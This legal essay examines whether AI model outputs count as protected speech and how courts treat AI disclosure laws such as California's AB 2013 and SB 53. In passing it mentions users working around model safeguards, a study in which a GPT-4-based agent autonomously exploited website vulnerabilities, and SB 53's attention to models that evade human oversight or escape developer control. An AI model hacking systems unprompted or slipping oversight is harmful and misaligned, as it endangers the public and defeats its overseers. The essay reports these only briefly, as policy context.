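In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court (2024) considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Five justices also wrote that the Texas law would probably violate the First Amendment if applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

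Justice Elena Kagan, writing for them, relied on older cases about editors. Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to its criticism, and Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. In both cases a private party had expressed itself by choosing and arranging other people's speech. By contrast, Congress could make law schools admit military recruiters, and California could make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, because running a recruitment service or a mall did not express anything. A business therefore has a claim if it is expressing something itself and the law would alter or disrupt that expression. Facebook and YouTube had such a claim because they wrote standards for which posts they disfavoured and built algorithms to apply them.

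Barthold argues that AI developers are editors in the same sense. They select the training data, set the objectives, and train the model to refuse some requests and to answer others in a certain way. As evidence, he cites Google's Gemini image generator, which produced Asian Vikings and black Nazis in early 2024. The public blamed Google for the slant of the pictures, and Google changed the system. He says people blamed Google because they understood that it controlled the opinions its product expressed.

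*Moody* leaves room for doubt about this argument. In a footnote, Kagan set aside feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without applying any standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, wrote separately that if people decide to remove posts that promote a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their judgment even though the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform that tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets it work out which posts those are. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted in Bangert's *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine* (2025), observed that researchers often cannot explain the decisions of AI systems and asked whether those decisions are as expressive as human ones.

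*Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, counted eight of the nine justices as sceptical to some degree. That seems too high, since four of the eight had only declined to decide a question that the case did not require them to decide. Barrett was also only asking questions, but lower courts have begun to treat them as if she had answered them. In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block SB 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children whose parents have not consented to them. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had argued that the feeds were their speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account of the ruling, quotes his finding that the companies' reliance on their algorithms' "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive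 judgment". AEI, a think tank, reports that he also found no showing that the feeds "reflect human editorial judgment". Both findings were preliminary and based on a limited record.

A chatbot resembles both kinds of feed. Developers train their models to follow written principles about what to refuse and how to treat contested subjects, which is close to Facebook applying its community standards. But they also train models on what users like, and a chatbot that flatters someone because flattery kept earlier users talking is closer to the feeds in Davila's case. On this reasoning, a law requiring chatbots to take the government's side in a political dispute would interfere with editorial choice, while a law against designs that encourage compulsive use might not.

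A company that counts as an editor can still lose a First Amendment challenge. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, an analysis by a privacy group, notes that most of the justices accepted that a state with a valid interest may regulate some curation. Texas lost because it wanted to correct the balance of opinion on the platforms, a reason the Court has repeatedly refused to accept. In January 2025, the Court unanimously upheld a federal law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. Bangert reports that the justices doubted whether the law directly regulated expression, because Congress had acted out of concern about foreign control of the app and its users' data.

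### The model's outputs

Salib's case against protecting outputs begins from the idea that speech needs a speaker with First Amendment rights. He considers each possible speaker and rejects them all:

- The model has no constitutional rights.
- The developer does not communicate through the outputs, because it builds a general model to discuss almost anything, including subjects it knows nothing about and opinions it would reject. It cannot predict particular answers either.
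- The user asks for something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than a friend's reply would be.

A corporation's rights derive from those of the people in it, so Salib concludes that the company cannot claim words as its own speech if none of those people said them.

Salib was writing against what he took to be an emerging consensus. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what models produce. They agreed that software has no rights, but thought outputs could count as the speech of the companies that create the models. They put more weight on users' rights to read what a model produces and to use it in their own speech. Their argument can therefore hold even if Salib is right that nobody is speaking.

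Barthold argues against requiring a human choice behind each output. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, he says, and nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. A library's owner may not know what views its books contain. The organisers of the Boston parade admitted almost everyone and had no single message, yet they won. This last example seriously weakens Salib's argument, because it shows that someone can be a protected editor without endorsing, or even having, a particular view. Salib can still reply that the marchers and the people who wrote the library's books had something to say, and that Pollock looked at his canvas before he exhibited it, whereas a developer never sees most of its model's answers.

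Each side seems to be right about a different level of the system. A developer has a good claim that its model's general character, including its tone and refusals, is the developer's own speech, but a poor claim that any particular answer is. A law requiring models to say that an election was stolen would override a choice the developer had made. A law forbidding them to explain how to make a nerve agent would mostly reinforce a choice developers already make, since Barthold himself lists help with illegal weapons among the things firms train their models to refuse. A company might object to that law's penalties or vague drafting, but it could hardly complain that the state had changed its message.

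Opponents of First Amendment protection also cite copyright. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that copyright law denies protection to works no human created and that the First Amendment should do the same. The comparison is weak because the two bodies of law have different purposes. For example, nobody can copyright a bare fact, but that does not allow the government to stop people from publishing facts.

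Whether AI outputs count as speech matters a great deal for laws against catastrophic misuse. Salib argues that such laws have to regulate outputs because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is safe, so regulators must judge the answers it produces. They may also need to act on answers that are only mildly dangerous, such as a recipe for tear gas, because a model that gives one may give more dangerous ones once millions of users look for ways around its safeguards. If outputs are fully protected speech, a state may be able to punish dangerous ones only under the test for incitement, which requires that the words be intended to cause imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A model's developer does not intend to cause such action, and the harm is not imminent because a pathogen takes time to make. Salib therefore expects the most effective safety laws to be hard to defend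 under the strictest tests.

Some of his own examples, though, involve no speech in the ordinary sense. In one study he describes, an assistant built on GPT-4 broke into websites without human direction and exploited eleven of the fifteen vulnerabilities the researchers tested. The assistant wrote code to do this, but it was not informing or persuading anybody. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who believes the First Amendment covers much of what chatbots do, treated software agents as an open question at a Washington panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026). She asked how the amendment applies, if at all, to an AI system that buys someone the wrong airline tickets. As companies sell more systems that act for their users, more of the rules about AI will concern conduct.

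### The user's right to receive outputs

Barthold thinks the best argument for protection rests on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it held that a city could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without regard to what he knew about it, because a bookseller who feared punishment would stock fewer lawful books and the public would lose access to them. Barthold applies the same reasoning to a developer that makes its model refuse harmless questions for fear of liability.

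Salib accepts that people have a right to listen to a speaker who has no rights, but he thinks the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to restrict such speech. That standard echoes *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person and the Court let the government refuse him a visa. Barthold, who lists victories for listeners, considers the case neither a win nor a loss for them.

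*Mandel* is a weak basis for a rule about chatbots because it concerned the admission of a foreigner, a matter on which courts defer to Congress and the president more than on almost any other. A reader who wants a text that somebody is willing to send is more like Lamont. If a state stopped adults from asking a chatbot about communism, *Mandel*'s visa standard would give them far too little protection. But even on Barthold's account, the right to receive information has limits. He notes that the Court protected a man's right to keep obscene films at home and later refused to extend that right to child sexual abuse material.

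A person can also use a model to write, so a model can be a tool for speech as well as a source of it. Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about such tools. Barthold points to a Minnesota tax on large purchases of paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 because it fell on newspapers. A law that burdens the press in particular still faces serious review, even if it regulates the tool instead of the words.

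### *Garcia* and the chatbot cases

The federal trial court in Orlando was one of the first to face these questions. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her teenage son died by suicide, alleging that he had become addicted to the service. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway largely refused.

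Garcia's lawyers had cited a decision about a talking cat named Blackie. The judges in that case would not hear a claim that somebody had infringed Blackie's free speech, because the cat was not a person, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Conway wrote in a footnote that the chatbot was not a person either. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this a straw man, since nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot and the companies Garcia sued have their own speech rights.

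Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", and she said the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The company had compared its service to video games and other media that the Supreme Court protects. Conway wrote that the question was how Character.AI resembled those media, not whether it did, according to Courthouse News, which quotes her order.

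She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas it expressed. Goldman calls that distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point when the complaint is that a character was too affectionate. But a court can decide, without evaluating anything the chatbot wrote, whether an app should have had a way to report problems.

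In *Garcia*, Conway did not rule that chatbot output is never speech, and a trial judge's order binds no other court. The free-speech group FIRE urged her to allow an immediate appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

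In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance on chatbot output. A lawsuit against OpenAI may produce some. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. In October the widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

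Neither suit challenges the validity of a statute. Judges developed most of the law of negligence and defective products, so a court that dismissed such a suit on free-speech grounds would not be overriding a recent vote by legislators. But if an appeals court held that chatbot output is fully protected speech, companies would soon cite the ruling to challenge AI statutes.

### The *Lochner* objection

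In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours a week, because it interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts. Courts used freedom of contract against economic regulation until 1937, when the Supreme Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women. Since then, judges have left economic policy almost entirely to legislatures. The 1938 decision on filled milk confirmed that approach, subject to the exceptions in its fourth footnote.

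Critics say that companies now use the First Amendment to recover what they lost in 1937. Their chief example is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing, and the Court struck the law down as a restriction on speech. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the decision could revive *Lochner* by letting judges second-guess ordinary economic regulation. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, agreed with Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* that the Constitution does not enact Herbert Spencer's free-market theories, but replied that it "does enact the First Amendment."

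AI makes the objection more serious, because chatbot companies mostly sell words. In *LLMs and SCOTUS*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan welcomes the result that the critics fear. He observes that since the New Deal the Supreme Court has let the government regulate almost anything in the economy, even wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals, while protecting speech more strongly than ever. He concludes that almost all regulation of AI is unconstitutional, but expects the Court to side with the government anyway. One of his readers replied that most proposed rules cover conduct, such as safety testing, discrimination and the handling of personal data, and that conduct does not become speech just because it eventually leads to text.

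A bank clerk who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law, and no court would treat the rejection letter as a protected opinion. If the bank replaces the clerk with a language model that outputs the word "declined", the output is still a decision about a loan. A court that treated it as speech would take lending policy away from legislatures merely because banks had changed their software. The same would happen in medicine, hiring and insurance as companies in those fields adopted AI, and judges would gain power over a growing part of the economy even though nobody had voted to give it to them.

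Defenders of protection answer that an official gains little when the public eats bad bread, but can use control over information to hide failures and weaken opponents. Barthold compares a government-controlled model to a Soviet library from which the authorities remove inconvenient books, though he says they could rewrite the model faster and without anyone noticing. He asks conservatives and liberals to imagine their opponents deciding what every chatbot may say about elections, immigration or race. He cites President Trump's July 2025 order requiring the models that federal agencies use to be free of "ideological dogmas". Barthold thinks the order may be lawful because the government can control its own speech, but that imposing the same requirement on every model would plainly be unlawful.

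This reply fits Ely's theory well. A majority that controls what voters can learn may prevent them from replacing it, which is the kind of failure he wanted judges to correct. The reply also explains why judges should not simply accept a legislature's claim that a law concerns safety, since officials could also describe a ban on criticism of a vaccine programme as a safety measure.

The reply applies to fewer laws than its supporters tend to assume. Requiring locks on a data centre or punishing a bank for discrimination gives officials no control over public opinion, and Barthold himself would let states regulate AI companies' cybersecurity, energy use and handling of data. A judge can separate many of these cases by asking whether the harm the state wants to prevent depends on someone reading the output and learning from it or being persuaded by it. A stolen model or a hacked hospital does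 not involve that kind of harm, but medical advice does its harm through a reader, so the state should have to justify regulating it as a restriction on speech. Instructions for making a nerve agent also do their harm through a reader, so a law against them is partly a law about speech. The state would have to defend it by showing how great the danger is and how little lawful speech the law suppresses.

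## Laws that make AI companies disclose information

A disclosure law lets a company build any model it likes and doesn't change what the model writes. For example, a developer can keep selling the same product once it has published the training-data summary that AB 2013 requires. But requiring the company to write that summary raises a constitutional difficulty, because the Supreme Court has applied the right not to speak even to statements of fact.

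xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. (The company has since become SpaceXAI, but the case keeps the old name.) Two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat the suit as an early test for other laws of this kind, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

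### What AB 2013 requires

Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* sets out the twelve items it has to cover, which fall into four groups:

- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- Contents: the number of data points, for which a range will do; the types of data point; whether copyright, trademark or patent covers any of the data; whether they include personal information; and whether they include aggregate consumer information.
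- Use: how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose; whether and why the developer cleaned or altered them; and whether it used synthetic data, which a developer generates instead of collecting.
- Dates: when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them.

The law covers both free and paid systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that small companies get no exemption. The statute also sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

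It is unclear how detailed a training data summary must be under California's AB 2013. An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings might learn which collection of images the developer used and when it gathered them, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, partner data and user data. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries and did not sue (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). xAI also posted a general summary. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI called this a precaution and said there was a real risk that California would find the summary insufficient.

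### The *Central Hudson* test and *Zauderer* review

A law that tells a speaker which subjects to address regulates the content of speech, and such laws normally face strict scrutiny. If the required statement is commercial speech, the state instead faces one of two tests that are easier to meet. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, as an advertisement does, but lower courts have extended the category to product warnings and contract negotiations.

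*Central Hudson* (1980) arose when New York forbade electric utilities to advertise in ways that encouraged people to use more electricity. The Court set out four questions:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, without misleading anyone? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
4. Is the rule more extensive than the interest requires?

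New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, and the ban directly served it. But the ban also covered advertisements for devices that use electricity efficiently, so it failed the fourth question. In later cases the Court required only a reasonable fit between the rule and its aim.

In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Court upheld that part of the decision. It reasoned that commercial speech deserves protection mainly because customers benefit from information, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts. Under *Zauderer* review, a required disclosure must be purely factual, uncontroversial, and reasonably related to the state's interest. The requirement also must not be unjustified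 or so burdensome that it discourages speech.

The choice between the tests could determine whether a court upholds AB 2013's requirement that developers disclose the date they first used each dataset. Under *Zauderer* review, California would only have to explain why a customer might reasonably care about the date, for instance because old data can make a model's answers outdated. Under the *Central Hudson* test, it would have to show that the dates actually help customers, and a judge could ask whether a shorter list of disclosures would inform them just as well.

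Judges disagree about when each test applies. Many use *Zauderer* review for rules that compel commercial speech and the *Central Hudson* test for rules that restrict it. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception that the state must qualify for to avoid the stricter test. A third group would apply *Zauderer* only to rules that correct deceptive advertising, as in the original case. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe this last view as a minority position that would put many ordinary product labelling rules in doubt if more judges adopted it.

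### How an abortion case unsettled the rule

Until 2018, a business that challenged a requirement to disclose facts would usually face *Zauderer* review and lose. That year, the Supreme Court decided *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The notice was true, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

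The *NIFLA* ruling gave companies two ways to challenge a required factual disclosure. They can argue that the subject is controversial even if the facts are not, or that the statement has too little to do with what they sell. xAI's motion overstates the ruling by citing it as a case in which the Court applied strict scrutiny. The Court called the notice requirement content-based but found that it would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to apply the stricter test. The Court also wrote that it was not questioning health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

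Justice Breyer warned in dissent that the majority's approach could put many ordinary disclosure laws in doubt. Lower courts have since had to decide how controversial a required disclosure can be.

### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

Most of the relevant rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the court upheld a city ordinance that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The warning was literally true, though the industry thought it alarmist, and the judges found that it did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy". They also held that *Zauderer* review can apply even when a state's purpose is not to prevent deception.

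However, a court can block a required warning because scientists dispute the risk. California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list of carcinogens, and it added the weedkiller glyphosate after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic. The federal Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the warning was controversial because reputable scientists disputed the risk. Unlike the phone shops, which had to pass on what a federal guideline contained, the glyphosate producers had to take one side of a scientific argument about their own product.

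Two decisions in 2024 concerned laws requiring something closer to an AI safety report. In one, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that a California law likely violated the First Amendment. The law made social media companies report to the state how, if at all, their terms of service dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. California called it a transparency measure about a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* quotes the judges' reply: "transparency into what?" They accepted that a platform's existing terms might be commercial speech, but held that its opinions about those terms were "different in character and kind" and that reporting under the state's headings would force it to reveal those opinions. They therefore applied strict scrutiny and found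 that the state could inform users in less intrusive ways, perhaps by requiring platforms to disclose whether they moderated a category of posts but not how they defined it.

The court also gave an example that could be used against any disclosure law. If a state made a platform reveal its managers' political affiliations, some customers would care and might leave. The judges thought this could not turn the information into commercial speech, so usefulness to customers cannot be the whole test.

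In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks before, the same court blocked part of California's children's design code. The code required online businesses to assess whether their features might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court wrote that this requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", according to EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief against it. California had promised to keep the resulting reports confidential, but the judges found that the First Amendment still applied because businesses had to write them. They left open two narrower reporting duties that did not require businesses to give a view on what was harmful.

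A year later the court ruled more favorably for a state in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The case concerned an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report price information to an agency, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret. The judges treated the reports as commercial speech, although the companies had no commercial reason to make them. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and its allies in support of California, relies heavily on this decision. It argues that makers of drugs or cigarettes never want to publish their products' dangers, and that disclosure laws exist for that reason.

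The latest ruling, on 9 November 2026, concerned California's climate laws. The court allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to estimate what its suppliers and customers emit, and a report on financial risk is largely a prediction about the weather, markets and future law. The result fits the pattern of the 2024 cases, in which the court was more suspicious of reports that relied more on judgment.

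The line is hard to apply. A platform's policy on hate speech already expresses a view of what hate speech is, so "the policy" and "opinions about the policy" overlap. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be separating disclosures that undercut a company's message from those that simply describe how a product works. That explains the glyphosate case, but the Berkeley warning survived even though it also drew customers' attention to something the sellers would rather they did not think about. A law's wording seems to matter as much as its subject. A state does better in court when it asks a company what it did than when it asks what the company thinks of a problem the state has named.

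### The free-speech claim against AB 2013

Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are factual, such as whether a dataset contains personal information. The items on intended purpose and the reasons for cleaning data are closer to explanations, though a company can answer them without taking a position on anything contested.

xAI therefore needed a broader argument, and its lawyers made three. They said that the summaries did not propose a transaction and so were not commercial speech. They said that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favoured some ideas over others, which Sokhansanj considers weak, since exempting a military system expresses no preference among viewpoints. And they said that the legislature wanted to find and correct "biases" in training data, and so was trying to influence what models write by putting pressure on what goes into them. If that was the purpose,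 AB 2013 would begin to resemble the Texas law in *Moody*, which sought to correct the balance of opinion on social media.

Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in Riverside, rejected xAI's argument about bias on 4 March 2026. He traced one of the company's main quotations to a trade union federation that had supported the bill, and found nothing in the statute that regulates a model because of its data. He saw nothing political in someone wanting to know whether a model had trained on medical literature before relying on it for medical questions. California has since told the appeals court that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from, so bias is more relevant to the law than his order suggests. Still, a law that helps customers look for bias does not dictate which views a developer's model should express.

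After deciding that the law probably regulated commercial speech, Bernal had to choose between the *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* tests. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. But he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was even further from that setting. This is the least convincing step in his reasoning, because the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, had held in the Berkeley case that *Zauderer* review is not limited to preventing deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is asking the appeals court to correct this step.

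The two sides then disagreed about whether anybody needs the information. xAI argued that customers judge a model by its performance, that few could learn anything from a description of its datasets, and that its existing reports on test results serve them better. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the summaries. He is surely right about hospitals, law firms and others that buy AI systems for serious work, and journalists can interpret technical facts for everyone else. If a state instead required every developer to publish test results, the alternative xAI prefers, each company would have to decide which tests were fair and what the scores meant, and it could then object that the state was compelling its judgments.

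Even so, Bernal conceded that further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law was broader than its purpose required. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

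There is a good objection to this. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the state has to justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the burdens of proof at this early stage follow the burdens at trial. In practice, the party with the burden loses when the evidence is thin, so if nobody yet knew whether the summaries did any good, California had arguably fallen short. xAI makes this point on appeal. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company says that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward, and that Bernal relied on speculation about what the state might prove later. Bernal's order named the *Central Hudson* test but gave the legislature the benefit of the doubt, which courts are not supposed to do under that test.

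### Trade secrets and vagueness

The Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. xAI says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. Competitors who learned where xAI found its data would get the same data.

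xAI makes its takings claim in two ways. The first is that forced publication is always a taking, because the owner of a secret has nothing left once everybody knows it. The second relies on a test in which a court weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI's best point here is about expectations, because it started building models in 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, and the law reaches back to 2022. The company also has a useful precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have exposed the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

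Bernal found that xAI had not shown that the law would affect any of its trade secrets (Weld, 2026, *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*). If general summaries like OpenAI's are enough to comply, xAI would not have to reveal trade secrets. California's lawyers make the same argument on appeal, and say that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to publish.

This defence creates a problem for the state. Vaguer summaries protect secrets better but tell customers less, and under the *Central Hudson* test California has to show that customers learn something useful. xAI has the opposite difficulty, since it has to maintain that the summaries would be a roadmap for rivals but meaningless to everyone else. That position is consistent, because an engineer can use facts that a casual user can't. But at the hearing in February, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients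 when discussing trade secrets, and California's supporters now cite the comparison against the company. States have long required food companies to list ingredients but have generally not required them to publish recipes, and the twelve items include both kinds of information.

xAI's last claim is that the law is too vague to obey. It complained that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", refers in one place to data used for training and in another to data used in development, and leaves developers guessing whether they must write "100 words or 100 pages". Vague rules are more dangerous when they concern speech, because a nervous company will say more than it has to, or may drop a dataset that it thinks officials would dislike. Bernal answered that a precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without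 trouble. He postponed the question of how training differs from development until there was more evidence. A legislature could easily fix most of these defects by adding definitions.

### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, where California's attorney general described the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Three judges heard the argument on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. By 28 November, Popular AI reports, the court had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his own court in the meantime, and AB 2013 remains in force.

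Forrest asks the right question. If a fact counts as commercial because some customer might want it, the state can make a company disclose almost anything. The judges in *X Corp.* saw this when they imagined a company having to list its managers' politics. California can answer that AB 2013 concerns what went into the product, which does not include a manager's politics. That answer doesn't seem to me sufficient for every case, but it is enough for this one.

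The appeals judges are reviewing only the refusal of a preliminary injunction. They could affirm it in a few pages or define commercial speech so narrowly that AB 2013 falls outside it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that such a narrow definition could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would damage them less. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that signed the brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI would probably lose but that the consequences would be severe if it won.

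### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 requires more judgment than AB 2013 does. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model is dangerous, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight.

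Every developer the law covers must also publish a report with basic facts about a new model before releasing it. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

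Developers must also disclose two kinds of information to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public. They must report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. As Sokhansanj and Arnold note, New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements, though it allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

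| What the company must supply | Examples | Closest Ninth Circuit rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A model's release date, languages, types of output and terms of use; whether outsiders tested it; a report that an incident happened | *CTIA* and *Stolfi*, which favour the state |
| The company's own judgments | Where to set a danger threshold; whether safeguards are adequate; the results of a risk assessment | *X Corp.*, and the November 2026 ruling on financial risk, which favour the company |
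| Answers to questions the state has framed | How the company approaches each of the ten subjects; its assessment of "catastrophic risk" as the statute defines it | *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which favours the company |

Requirements to disclose facts are fairly safe from being struck down. Release dates and lists of supported languages are ordinary consumer information, and regulators have long made companies report accidents. A developer may have to judge whether an event counts as an incident, as airlines already do.

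The summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to legal challenge because they belong in two rows of the table. They require the company to form a judgment, and the judgment is about a danger that legislators have defined. A developer's lawyer would compare this to the children's design code, which also made businesses assess a risk the state had chosen and explain how they would reduce it. The lawyer would add that experts and politicians disagree about how dangerous advanced models are. The option to report finding no such risk would not help the state much, because the platforms in *X Corp.* won even though they could have reported that their terms did not address extremism.

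California would have good answers. The design code required businesses to judge other people's speech by its effect on children, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to address physical harm from its own product. The developer chooses its own thresholds and wording, so it need not adopt the state's opinion. SB 53 also makes large developers carry out their frameworks, which regulates conduct, and a report on whether a company followed its own safety procedure looks like the paperwork in any regulated industry. I think these answers should succeed for most of the framework. They are less certain to succeed for the published risk assessments, because publishing the report is the law's aim there and the report consists entirely of the developer's opinion.

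The reports on internal use have a different weakness. They can cover models that have never been offered for sale, so they are hard to classify as commercial speech under any definition that depends on a sale. If a court held that they were not commercial speech, the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. *NetChoice v. Bonta* suggests that keeping the reports confidential does not exempt them from First Amendment review, but it may help the state pass that test, because confidential reporting to an agency is a narrower measure than publication.

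SB 53 is better protected than AB 2013 against a claim that it takes property. Sokhansanj points out that developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish under SB 53, and that the state must leave them out of its own public reports. But this lets companies make the first decision about what to withhold from the public.

Neither Sokhansanj and Arnold in June 2026 nor Transformer in July mentions any suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both say that a broad ruling in xAI's case could threaten those laws indirectly. A company that wanted to challenge SB 53 would have reason to wait for the Ninth Circuit's decision on the law xAI is challenging, which is easier to attack.

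### Who decides what the public may know

Disclosure laws raise the countermajoritarian difficulty in an unusual way, because a judge who voids one overrules the majority that passed it and also keeps information from later majorities. Unlike a product ban, a law that makes a company publish facts leaves customers to decide what to buy and voters to decide whether they want stricter rules.

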